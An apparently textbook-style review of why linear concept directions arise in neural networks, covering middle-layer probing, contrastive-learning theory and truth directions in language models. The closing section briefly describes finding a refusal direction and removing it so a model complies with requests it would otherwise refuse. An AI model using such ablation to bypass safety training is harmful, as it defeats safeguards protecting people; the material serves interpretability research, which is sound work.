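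Next-token prediction also uses one-hot targets, since each training example has a single next token. But the same context can be followed by different tokens in different examples. In the earlier four-word example, each context could be followed by either of two words that shared a concept, and the word vectors formed a square. If each context could be followed by only one word, the vectors would have formed a tetrahedron. Parallel concept vectors in language models therefore depend on contexts that don't determine every concept of the next word.

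A large language model can't form a regular simplex for its whole vocabulary, because a simplex with K corners needs K − 1 dimensions. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens but only several thousand dimensions.

### Why probes often work best in the middle layers

Lee and colleagues find that experiments on language models often show the most accurate probes and the most effective steering in the middle layers. The depth law and neural collapse might instead suggest that concepts are clearest in the last layer, which is the only layer that much of the theory of linear representations covers.

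For sentiment and toxicity, probing and steering work best in the middle layers and less well after that. Probes for the location of places and the dates of events stop improving about halfway through the network. A study of six features, including sycophancy, hallucination and truthfulness, found that probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Lee and colleagues also note that reports of nonlinear representations most often concern the last layer.

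Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Skean and co-workers that uses information theory, geometry and stability to explain why middle layers often provide better representations in general. However, they consider it an open problem why linear representations in particular are more common in those layers.

The theory and the experiments don't strictly contradict each other, because they concern different properties. Jiang and colleagues' theorems are about whether concept vectors are parallel, most directly the vectors between tokens such as "king" and "queen". The experiments mostly test whether a probe can read a property of a whole text, or whether adding a vector changes the output. The vectors between words that differ in gender could be parallel even if the final embedding no longer contained the sentiment of an earlier sentence.

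Some evidence suggests that later layers discard such information. He and Su used their regression to predict the current and previous tokens as well as the next one. Predictions of the next token improved from lower to higher layers, but predictions of the current and previous tokens got worse. A property of the preceding text is useful in the final layer only to the extent that it affects the next token. After "The film was dull from start to", the next word is almost certainly "finish", so the final embedding doesn't have to encode that the review is negative. This evidence relies on the same index numbers as their law, so it warrants the same caution.

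The linear theory of compression gives a possible mechanism. A concept that the training labels don't distinguish is part of the variation within classes, so later layers shrink it relative to the differences between classes. A probe could compensate with larger weights if the vectors were exact, but if each layer also contains noise of a fixed size, the probe's accuracy falls. Wang, Li and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain the common practice of adding extra layers to image models during pretraining and removing them before using the models for other tasks. The layers just before the removed ones are less collapsed, and in earlier experiments less collapse was associated with better transfer.

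If early layers make a concept separable and later layers compress whatever isn't needed for the output, the concept's probe accuracy will peak somewhere in between. This explanation fits the experiments, but the theorem on compression covers linear classifiers with fixed classes, and extending it to transformers trained on text is speculative. The depth law can't explain the peak, because under it α either rises or falls steadily from the inputs to the targets.

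In a transformer, steering may also work better before the last layer because a change to a middle-layer vector passes through all the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions in the text. A change to the final embedding affects only the next token's logits, and the unembeddings determine by how much. The best layer for steering may therefore depend on how much computation remains, even if the concept is equally linear in every layer.

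Measuring α at every layer of a language model would help distinguish these explanations. If compression is responsible, the concept vectors could stay parallel, or become more parallel, while they shrink relative to the noise and the probes get worse. If the later layers fold the representation, α should fall after the middle layers.

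## Why self-supervised training yields features that a linear probe can read

In the multi-task experiments and theories described earlier, the labels specified the concepts. Large models mostly train without such labels. In self-supervised training, the training signal comes from the data itself. Predictive methods hide part of an input and train the model to predict it from the rest, as language models do with the next token. Contrastive methods make altered copies of each image, called augmentations or views, for example by cropping or recolouring it. They train the network to give similar vectors to two views of the same image (a positive pair) and dissimilar vectors to views of two independently drawn images (a negative pair).

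Neither method uses labels showing which images contain dogs, yet a linear probe trained on the resulting vectors can often identify them. Most theorems on this topic show that, under certain conditions on the data, a low self-supervised loss guarantees an accurate probe. They explain why concepts are decodable, but they don't establish whether concept vectors are parallel.

### Positive pairs that share a class

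Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assume that every input comes from a latent class, which the network never sees. The two members of a positive pair, x and x⁺, are independent draws from the same class. The negative example x⁻ comes from a class chosen at random. The loss is

log₂(1 + exp(−f(x)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)))).

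Here f(x⁺) − f(x⁻) acts as a linear classifier for x. The loss is a convex function of the score, so replacing f(x⁺) and f(x⁻) with the means of their classes can only lower the expected loss. The result is the loss of a linear classifier whose weights are the difference between two class means. Sometimes the negative example comes from the same class as x. The two means then cancel, and the loss is at least 1. If this happens with probability τ, it follows that

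classifier loss ≤ (contrastive loss − τ)/(1 − τ),

where the left side is an average over pairs of classes. With ten equally common classes, τ is 0.1, and a contrastive loss of 0.19 guarantees a classifier loss of at most 0.1. Every misclassified input has a loss of at least 1, so the classifier makes errors on at most 10% of inputs. The inequality holds for every function f, however training found it.

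The bound can be loose if the members of a class differ. Suppose squares and circles are the two latent classes and colour varies at random within each. A network represents shape with a very large first coordinate and colour with a second coordinate of +1 or −1. The class means separate the shapes perfectly. But when the negative example has the same shape as x, the colours raise the average loss from 1 to about 1.31. The overall contrastive loss is therefore about 0.66 instead of 0.5, and the bound guarantees only that the classifier's loss is at most 0.31. The example also shows why contrastive training tends to discard anything that positive pairs don't share.

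The assumption of independent draws is a more serious weakness. Two crops of one photograph share the same dog, lighting and lawn, whereas two independent draws from the class "dog" would share only the class.

### Views that are independent given the label

Prediction leads to a similar result. Suppose a model predicts one part of the input, x₂, from another part, x₁, and the two are independent once we know a label y, which is +1 or −1. If x₂ has mean v for y = 1 and −v for y = −1, the best prediction in squared error is

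v·(2p − 1), where p is the probability of y = 1 given x₁.

The first part carries information about the second only through the label, so all predictions lie on one line, and a linear probe along v recovers p. *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (2020) proves a linear version for several labels. The result requires the covariance between x₂ and the labels to have full rank, which in this example means v isn't zero.

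For contrastive learning, *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models* (2020) assumes that the two views are independent given some hidden variable h. Contrastive training compares how often two views occur together with how often chance would pair them. Under this assumption, the ratio is

p(x, x′)/(p(x)p(x′)) = Σ p(h | x)·p(x′ | h)/p(x′),

where the sum runs over the values of h. For any fixed x′, the ratio is a linear function of the probabilities p(h | x). If h has few values, a vector with few dimensions can therefore carry everything the loss rewards.

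HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, object that two augmentations of a photograph are independent given the hidden variable h only if h is the photograph itself, so h has as many values as there are images. In their example, where augmentation adds a little noise to each image, they expect the earlier theorem to require a very large, possibly infinite, number of dimensions.

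### The graph of augmentations

HaoChen and colleagues replace independence with a condition on how views overlap. Every possible view is a node in a graph, and the weight w(x, x′) of the edge between two views is the probability that they form a positive pair. Two very different dogs may have no view in common but still be connected through a chain of similar dogs. The loss is

−2·E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²].

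Let w(x) be the total weight of the edges at x, and let A be the matrix with entries w(x, x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)). Up to a constant, the loss is the sum of squared differences between the entries of A and the scaled inner products √(w(x)w(x′))·f(x)·f(x′). The k-dimensional vectors f(x) that minimize the loss are therefore given by the k leading eigenvectors of A, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, up to a rotation and the scaling by w(x).

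A graph with four views shows how this separates two clusters. Suppose each image can produce two views with equal probability. For 45% of images, these are a cat's face and a cat's body, and for another 45% a dog's face and a dog's body. The other 10% show both animals and are divided evenly among the four combinations of one cat view and one dog view. Given the first view in a positive pair, the probabilities of the second are:

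| First view | Cat face | Cat body | Dog face | Dog body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Cat body | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Dog face | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Dog body | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

All four views are equally common, so this table is also the matrix whose eigenvectors we need. The first eigenvector is (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1. The second, (1, 1, −1, −1), has eigenvalue 0.9 and separates cats from dogs. The other two distinguish faces from bodies within each species, and both have eigenvalue 0.05. In two dimensions, the best representation is (1, 0.95) for both cat views and (1, −0.95) for both dog views, up to a rotation. A probe along the second coordinate labels every view correctly.

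No probe can read "face or body" from this representation, because the augmentations turn faces into bodies so often that merging the two lowers the loss. The choice of augmentations therefore determines which concepts a small representation retains. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) allows no negative entries in the vectors, which removes the freedom to rotate them. Under latent-class assumptions, the method recovers the features of the latent classes up to scaling and order.

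HaoChen and colleagues prove that if the number of feature dimensions, k, is at least twice the number of classes, the probe's error is at most a multiple of ε/φ², ignoring logarithmic factors. ε is the lowest possible error rate when guessing an image's label from one view. φ measures how well the graph divides into k/2 groups, rounded down. In any such division, the worst group is the one with the largest share of its positive pairs leading out of it, and φ is the smallest that share can be across all divisions.

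In the example, the smallest permitted k is 4, and both ε and φ are 0.05. The ratio is 20, which is too large to usefully limit an error rate, even though two dimensions are enough for a perfect probe. The bound becomes useful only when k is more than twice the number of clusters, because any division into more groups than there are clusters must cut through a well-connected cluster.

### A readable concept need not be parallel

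The same loss can produce parallel or non-parallel concept vectors, depending on the number of dimensions. Suppose the items differ in shape and colour, and the two items in a positive pair share a shape 75% of the time and, independently, a colour 75% of the time. The eigenvalues are 1 for the constant vector, 0.5 for shape, 0.5 for colour and 0.25 for their interaction.

With three dimensions, the best representation drops the interaction, so the parallelism score α is 1. With four, it keeps the interaction, which gives an interaction ratio of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and lowers α to 1/3. A probe trained on items of both colours reads shape perfectly in both cases. In the three-dimensional case, the limit on dimensions makes the vectors parallel, whichever optimizer finds the minimum.

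### When the text supplies the label

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) builds on the idea that many classification tasks can be phrased as sentence completion. To classify a film review, for example, one can append "This film is" and compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad". Their log-odds are f(x)·(g(good) − g(bad)), so the difference between the two unembeddings is already a linear probe. The probe is accurate whenever the model ranks the two words correctly.

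A low loss limits how wrong these probabilities can be. If the cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by ε, Pinsker's inequality implies that the model's estimate of P(good) − P(bad) is off by at most √(2ε) on average. For example, an excess of 0.02 allows an average error of up to 0.2.

But the average covers all contexts in the training distribution. If only one context in 10,000 is a review with this ending, an average excess of 0.001 could still mean an excess of 10 on those reviews. The argument also applies only to the embedding after the added phrase, so it doesn't explain why a probe could read sentiment partway through the review or in a middle layer.

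### When two trained models agree

Other theorems concern whether different training runs must lead to the same representation. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove an earlier version of the result by Marconato and colleagues for a broad family of models. The family includes language models such as GPT-2, as well as contrastive predictive coding, in which a model picks the correct image patch from a set of alternatives.

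If two models f and f′ assign the same probabilities, they also have the same log-odds. For any two possible targets y and z, therefore,

f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(z)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(z)).

In a model with d dimensions, d pairs of targets give d equations of this kind. If the differences are linearly independent in both models, solving the equations gives f′(x) = A·f(x) for one invertible matrix A. This diversity condition requires at least d + 1 possible targets.

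Real models never assign exactly the same probabilities, so Roeder and colleagues measured how closely a linear map could align pairs of trained models. For contrastive networks trained on CIFAR-10, alignment improved during training and with more data and wider layers. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the last layers were more linearly related than three earlier layers. The theorem concerns models of equal dimension, but these four differ in dimension, so the GPT-2 comparison extends the result rather than testing it directly.

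This kind of agreement explains why probes work equally well across runs. If f′ = Af, a probe w for the first model becomes the probe A⁻ᵀw for the second and gives every input the same score. But the agreement doesn't explain why either probe works. Two models could satisfy f′ = Af exactly and both represent shape and colour as the flat square from earlier, where no linear probe can separate "same" from "different".

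*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes between models agreeing with each other and models recovering the latent variables that generated the data, which is the stronger property. According to HaoChen and colleagues' summary, *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) proves such recovery for one specific kind of data.

A simple case shows how contrastive learning can recover latent variables up to an orthogonal map, which means a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Suppose each input x comes from a latent vector z of length 1, all directions are equally likely, and z′ is its partner in a positive pair with a density proportional to exp(κ·z·z′). If the model's vectors also have length 1 and the loss multiplies their inner products by κ, the loss is lowest when

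κ·f(x)·f(x′) = κ·z·z′ + c(x),

where c(x) doesn't depend on x′. For x′ = x, both inner products are 1, so c(x) is zero. The model therefore reproduces every inner product between latent vectors, and only an orthogonal map does that if the two spaces have the same dimension.

If a concept is the sign of one latent coordinate, flipping that sign moves f(x) along the same line whatever the other coordinates are, so the concept vectors are parallel, although their lengths can differ. But a linear probe cannot separate inputs by whether two coordinates have the same sign, even with the same perfect recovery. These theorems therefore establish a linear concept representation only with the further assumption that the concepts are linear in the latent variables.

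### Why a low contrastive loss can be uninformative

The graph theorem requires views of different dogs to overlap. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash et al., 2022) tested this by training a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with residual connections, on augmented views of 5,000 images from a single CIFAR-10 class. The network learned to identify which image a new view came from with more than 99.5% accuracy, so views of different images hardly overlap, even with the standard augmentations.

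With no overlap, each image forms its own cluster in the graph, and every cluster has the same eigenvalue of 1. The eigenvectors therefore don't favor the division between cats and dogs over any other. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, for two equally common classes and few dimensions relative to the number of images, any representation can be changed into one that has the same or lower contrastive loss but on which every linear probe performs close to chance. The construction shuffles which image receives which vector, so views of the same image still agree and different images still differ, but the classes are mixed up. In this setting, no bound based only on the data, the contrastive loss and the dimension can guarantee better-than-chance accuracy.

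Saunshi and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are lists of +1s and −1s. The label depends on the first few entries, and the augmentation multiplies all the others by a random factor between 0 and 1. The signs don't change, so each view still identifies its input. They compared two representations constructed by hand with three trained ones:

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Probe accuracy |
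|---|---|---|
| Constructed, good | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed, spurious | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network, Adam | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network, Adam and weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear map | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear map has the highest loss of the five but a nearly perfect probe. It keeps positive pairs close by giving little weight to the entries that the augmentation shrinks, since shrinking a weighted entry changes its output. A nonlinear network can compute the entries' signs, which the augmentation doesn't affect. The two trained networks have almost the same loss but differ by about 15 percentage points in accuracy, so the training procedure matters too. But weight decay is an explicit penalty, so this difference isn't due to implicit bias alone. Saunshi and colleagues also found large differences between Adam and stochastic gradient descent with the same architecture.

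HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, turn the observation about linear maps into a general theorem. They count only the clusters that the chosen type of model can represent, by outputting 1 on the cluster and 0 on all other data. In a similar example, inputs have d entries and augmentation leaves s of them unchanged. Any linear map with s output dimensions that minimises the loss then allows a perfect linear probe for any one of those s entries. If the model can represent any function, every linear probe fails on the features from some minimisers unless there are more than 2^(d−1) output dimensions (about half a million for d = 20). The guarantee for linear maps comes from the architecture, since the theorem covers every minimiser in the linear class, whichever optimizer is used.

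Experiments on images show a similar effect. Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 image, which made its views easy to identify. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network without convolutions or attention) reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet, but probes on their vectors performed close to chance. The ResNet did not use the added pixels, and its probe remained accurate.

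Under the standard augmentations without added pixels, all three architectures gave similar results. But by deliberately changing the training procedure and slightly modifying the ResNet, Saunshi and colleagues found representations with a low contrastive loss and poor probe accuracy, so a low loss alone doesn't guarantee good accuracy. Ordinary training avoids these solutions despite their low loss. Because the experiment changed both the training procedure and the architecture, it doesn't show how much of this is due to the optimizer and how much to the architecture.

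*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about latent variables. The contrastive loss doesn't determine the geometry of the representation if the data violate the paper's diversity condition. In its experiments, structural constraints on the model solved this problem, but more data did not.

### Where gradient descent enters

Gradient descent can matter even when all minimisers have the same geometry, because training may stop before it reaches one. In the earlier example with shape, colour and four dimensions, suppose each kind of item has its own freely trainable vector, and the four vectors start equally short and mutually orthogonal. Under gradient flow on the spectral loss, the strength of each eigenvector then follows the growth equation from Saxe and colleagues' theory and ends at its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue for shape is twice that of the interaction, so shape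 grows first. With a starting strength of 10⁻⁶ and time in the units of that equation, α is 0.99 at time 15, 0.92 at time 20 and 0.59 at time 25, and it ends at 0.33. The concept vectors are nearly parallel for a while because the interaction grows later, much as in the supervised theory of Yang and colleagues.

Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, analyse stochastic gradient descent in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU-like units. Each input combines a few active features, out of d possible ones, with dense noise of much larger norm. Each feature has its own direction. Without augmentation, the two inputs in a positive pair are identical, and the noise distinguishes one pair from another better than the features do, because features recur across inputs. Wen and Li prove that the network's representations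 then reflect almost nothing but noise. The contrastive loss still approaches zero, but linear probes fail to predict labels that depend on the features.

The augmentation in this model hides a random half of the input's entries in one view and the other half in the other view. The noise in the two halves is independent, so the network can no longer use it to match the views. Each feature is spread over many entries, so it survives in both views. Early in training, the network's weights along the feature directions grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on how often the features occur. Eventually each hidden unit responds strongly to only a few features, and every feature has some units that respond strongly to it alone. A linear probe then needs only slightly more than d labelled examples.

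Units devoted to a single feature change by nearly the same amount when that feature appears, whatever other features are present, as parallel concept vectors require. Units that respond to several features may still add interactions between them. Much of the result comes from the data, because the two views share only the features, and noise can't help match them. The analysis of training also shows that small random weights develop into units for individual features in a feasible number of steps.

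In their proof, Wen and Li adjust the units' thresholds by hand during training and include weight decay within a specified range, so the result isn't purely due to implicit bias. The guarantee covers only a limited window of training steps. They regard deeper networks, and data in which features combine into higher-level ones, as an open problem.

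## Truth, refusal and misalignment: training explanations for safety-relevant directions

Text rarely marks its statements as true or false, yet linear probes can often separate true statements from false ones in a language model's internal vectors. Next-token prediction doesn't directly reward identifying true statements, so some regularity in text must make truth useful for prediction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. After a claim that the Moon landing was a hoax, for example, a model that recognises the falsehood can raise the probability of a claim that the Earth is flat. In a small transformer they built, this co-occurrence produces a truth direction.

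### Do false statements occur together?

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on real text using the *MAVEN-FACT* corpus (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which labels each event in an article as certain, possible or ruled out. They kept 71,274 events labeled "certainly true" or "certainly false", from 2,913 articles. About 2.1% were certainly false. If false events were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be false in 0.044% of cases. The observed share was 0.09%, about twice as high.

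However, these labels don't measure whether statements are true. The annotators judged from the text alone whether an event happened, using cues such as negation. In "The army did not attack the town", the attack would presumably count as certainly false even if the sentence is true. The check therefore shows that events the text presents as not having happened cluster in the same articles. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the articles as news, but they come from English Wikipedia, according to *MAVEN* (2020), the dataset that Li and colleagues added their labels to. Outright falsehoods should be rare there, so although the hypothesis is plausible, this corpus barely tests it.

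### What a model gains by tracking truth

The toy data consist of four-token sequences, such as "France Paris Italy Rome", that alternate subjects and attributes. Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from a set of A attributes.

Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute and can detect whether a sequence is true before predicting its last token. If the sequence is true, the model's loss is zero. If it is false, the model can only spread its probability evenly over all attributes, so its loss is log A. Its average loss is therefore (1 − ρ)·log A.

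A model that ignores the first pair has to use the same distribution in both cases. When A is large, it does best to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and every other attribute about (1 − ρ)/A. Its average loss is then

−ρ·log ρ − (1 − ρ)·log((1 − ρ)/A) = H(ρ) + (1 − ρ)·log A,

where H(ρ) = −ρ·log ρ − (1 − ρ)·log(1 − ρ) is the binary entropy of the true rate. Tracking truth therefore lowers the loss by H(ρ). The gain is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is 0.69, and falls to 0.056 at ρ = 0.99. The first pair almost always reveals whether the sequence is true, because a randomly drawn attribute is rarely the correct one.

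### How a comparison becomes a linear separation

The theory concerns a transformer with a single attention layer that gives equal weight to all tokens so far, followed by normalisation, which divides a vector by its length. Each token has its own entry for its role as an input and another for its role as an output, and each position has an entry too. Training changes only one matrix, which determines what each token adds to the vector. Ravfogel and colleagues found that it learns roughly the following pattern, with positive numbers a and b:

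- "France" adds b times the output vector of "Paris" and subtracts a times the input vector of "France".
- "Paris" adds a times the input vector of "France" and subtracts b times the output vector of "Paris".

After "France Paris", the two tokens' contributions cancel, because the second removes the memorised answer that the first supplied. After "France Rome", nothing cancels, and the summed vector has four perpendicular parts, for "Paris", "France", "Italy" and "Rome". The vector is therefore longer when the stated answer differs from the memorised one.

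At the attribute token, the vector also contains the token's own input vector and a position vector, both of length 1. Its squared length is 2 for a true pair and 2 + (a² + b²)/2 for a false one, which is 6 if a = b = 2. Normalisation divides the position entry, which is 1 in both cases, by the vector's length. The entry becomes 1/√2, or 0.71, for the true pair and 1/√6, or 0.41, for the false one, so a threshold of 0.56 separates all true pairs from all false ones.

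Ravfogel and colleagues' Theorem 2 generalises this example to matrices whose corresponding coefficients are positive but not necessarily equal. It also gives a margin for the equal case, but the formula omits the factor of ½ that comes from averaging over two tokens, so the stated margin is too large. This error doesn't affect the separation.

The theorem also shows that without normalisation, no linear separator exists at the attribute token. Before normalisation, the vector is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The vectors for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" therefore have the same sum as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Any linear score gives the two true pairs the same total as the two false ones, so it can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it. This is the "same or different" problem from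 the flat square of shapes and colours, with "true" in place of "same". Normalisation adds the nonlinearity that makes the true and false pairs linearly separable.

The model can use the same difference in length to adjust its confidence. In "France Paris Italy", only the memorised answer "Rome" remains as a candidate next token, and normalising a short vector makes the logit of "Rome" large. In "France Rome Spain", the memorised answers "Paris" and "Madrid" both remain, with equal logits, and normalisation makes both smaller. The model's prediction is therefore sharper after a true pair, as Ravfogel and colleagues prove in Theorem 1.

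### What gradient descent contributes

Theorem 3 shows that gradient descent produces the matrix pattern above in a version of the model without position vectors, up to errors of order 1/N in each entry, where N is the number of subjects. Training starts from zero and takes two steps on the loss for the first attribute and one on the loss for the second, with a step size proportional to N.

The first step stores the correct answers, so "France" adds the output vector of "Paris". The vector for "France" then contains equal parts "France" and "Paris". Because normalisation removes any effect of length, the second step can only turn this vector toward "Paris", which means subtracting "France". The third step concerns sequences such as "France Paris Italy", where the remainder from "France" is no longer useful. In true sequences, "Paris" always accompanies this remainder, so gradient descent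 makes "Paris" cancel it.

False sequences contribute only negligible terms to all three steps. The truth direction in this theorem is therefore a by-product of removing leftovers from true sequences, and the proof doesn't use the gain H(ρ). The pattern arises even at ρ = 1, when all training data are true and tracking truth gains nothing, so it is an implicit bias of gradient descent, combined with normalisation and fixed attention. In the toy experiments, a model trained only on true sequences still separated them from false ones.

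The result changes when training can also adjust the attention. At ρ = 1, the model then learns to attend only to the current token. This removes the leftovers more simply, but it leaves no information for judging the first pair, so no truth direction appears. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights at ρ = 0.999, a truth direction did appear, though later than at lower values of ρ. They show that true sequences push attention toward the current token, but they don't explain why a few false sequences are enough to prevent this. An obvious candidate is the gain from tracking truth, which exists only when some sequences are false.

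The training procedure in Theorem 3 is also very different from ordinary training. It uses three very large steps, each on a chosen part of the loss, whereas the experiments that trained all weights used thousands of small Adam steps on the whole loss.

### Memorisation first, truth later

The main experiment with all weights trained used a one-layer model, 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a true rate of 0.99. The model memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches. At first it predicted them even after a false pair, and a linear classifier could not detect false sequences. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, the classifier's performance rose abruptly. At about the same time, the model began to assign the correct attribute a lower probability in false sequences.

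The order makes sense, because the model must learn the correct attribute before it can compare a stated one with it. Memorising a fact also lowers the loss much more than tracking truth does. Guessing at random among 512 attributes gives a loss of 6.2, while tracking truth lowers the loss by only 0.056 per sequence.

As in the theory, the classifier worked only after normalisation. For a true pair, the trained input vectors of the subject and attribute were roughly opposite along their largest component, so their average was small. With three layers, the model in four of five runs instead detected truth at the first attribute and copied the result to the second subject.

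Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, and joined pairs of statements that were both true or both false. Small transformers with two, five and nine layers again memorised quickly and only later represented truth linearly. By the end of training, the last hidden layer separated true from false almost perfectly. But each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment can't show whether different relations share a truth direction.

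Ravfogel and colleagues tested what the hypothesis implies for behaviour by having Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model, complete statements about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct answer was about 4.55 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. They then added three times the difference between the mean vectors of true and false statements at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements. The direction therefore affects the output, but the experiment doesn't show that co-occurrence in the training data created it.

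The training history of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, gives more direct evidence about origins. For each checkpoint, Ravfogel and colleagues measured how often the model completed a fact correctly, how much more uncertain it was after false statements (the difference in entropy), and how well a linear probe detected whether the preceding statements were true:

| Training step | Facts completed | Added uncertainty after false statements | Probe AUROC |
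|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The phases overlap much more than in the toy model. The probe improved while the model was still memorising, perhaps because training kept introducing new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalisation makes truth separable in Pythia, where the signal emerged gradually across many layers. The central step of their mechanism may therefore not operate there.

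The paper presents the mechanism as one possible route among several. The theory covers only a single relation, assumes that false attributes are uniformly random, and leaves out logical connections between facts. "Truth" in the model means only the attribute that is frequent for a subject in the training data, so a popular misconception could count as true.

### Truthful and untruthful speakers

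Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a related explanation in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Models train on text from many sources, and the truthful ones may share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can predict text better by inferring what kind of source wrote it. Joshi and colleagues call a group of similar sources a persona. If truthful sources form a persona, a model can recognise it and continue truthfully even on topics it hasn't seen that source write about.

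The mechanism of Ravfogel and colleagues doesn't need cues from style or a named source. Their sequences have neither, so the model can only check the first pair against a memorised fact. In real text, a model can use both these cues and memorised facts.

Joshi and colleagues tested their account on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, using questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe on the vectors for the question alone partly predicted whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65%. They then fine-tuned the model on truthful or untruthful answers to some questions and tested it on others. Fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the share of answers that another model judged truthful from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on untruthful ones lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on two ordinary question sets of the same size gave 24% and 38%, so practice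 at answering questions doesn't explain the improvement.

On a second dataset of misconceptions, human judges rated 54% of answers truthful before fine-tuning, 59% after truthful fine-tuning and 31% after untruthful fine-tuning. Only the decrease exceeds the margin of error. Part of the improvement on the first dataset may come from superficial patterns, since "no" is often the right answer there.

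Joshi and colleagues tested the role of the training data more directly by training four-layer transformers on synthetic equations from invented sources. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so the same symbol might stand for addition in one source's equations and subtraction in another's. In one dataset, two sources nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each source was truthful on a different set of operators. Probes trained on half the operators transferred better to the other half in the first dataset, while results in the second varied widely between runs.

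A truth direction that generalises therefore depends on how truthfulness is distributed across sources, which is a property of the data. The experiment gives no evidence that gradient descent in particular is responsible. Its task was also easier than learning from real text, because each equation began with a token that identified its source. Joshi and colleagues caution that the features shared by truthful sources could be spurious, so a model might track a style that often accompanies truth.

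### Is there one truth direction?

Neither account guarantees a single truth direction for all subjects. A source may be reliable about medicine but not history, and a model may use one method to compare a stated answer with a memorised fact and another to check a sum.

The evidence on how well truth probes generalise is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalise well, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a sentence is negated. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks transfer poorly and use almost entirely different entries of the activation vectors. Pairs of probes with more similar directions transferred better (correlation 0.59). The second paper's probes read the last layer at the end of the model's own output, while much of the earlier work on truth directions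 uses statements in the input. The two lines of work may therefore partly concern different properties.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that whether a truth probe generalizes to negated statements depends partly on the layer. They trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind. But between layers 4 and 10, they ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time, with an AUROC near 0. Probes in the middle layers also worked on negated statements.

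A mechanism that only compares a stated answer with a memorised one would produce the same reversal. In "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the stated country doesn't match the memorised one, although the sentence is true. Later layers would then have to combine the result of the comparison with the negation. This interpretation connects the two papers, but neither tested it.

The step from false to true points in nearly opposite directions for plain and negated sentences, a reversal that resembles a negative parallelism score. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lay along one that doesn't. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.38 and 0.1. At layer 12 both were about 0.33, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse dominated. Bürger and co-workers had earlier examined only layer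 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues interpret that subspace as a transitional stage.

For the harder tasks, arithmetic and counting cities, truth became decodable later and its direction changed more from layer to layer than for simple facts. Asking the model to assess whether a statement is correct also changed the direction. Poulis and colleagues cite two other results that bear on whether truth directions are universal. Liu and co-workers found that probes generalised better after training on more than 40 datasets, and Ying and co-workers found boundaries between empirical, logical and fictional truth.

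Probes' failures to transfer are more informative than the angles between probes, because the angles depend on the choice of coordinates. The successes and failures together suggest that models have a fairly general direction for simple facts in the middle and late layers, but that this direction doesn't extend reliably to statements that require several steps of computation.

### Refusal and deception

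Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, usually by fine-tuning it on such requests paired with refusals. Researchers find a refusal direction by recording the model's internal vectors just before it begins its answer, then subtracting the mean for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones. Removing this direction from the vectors can make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

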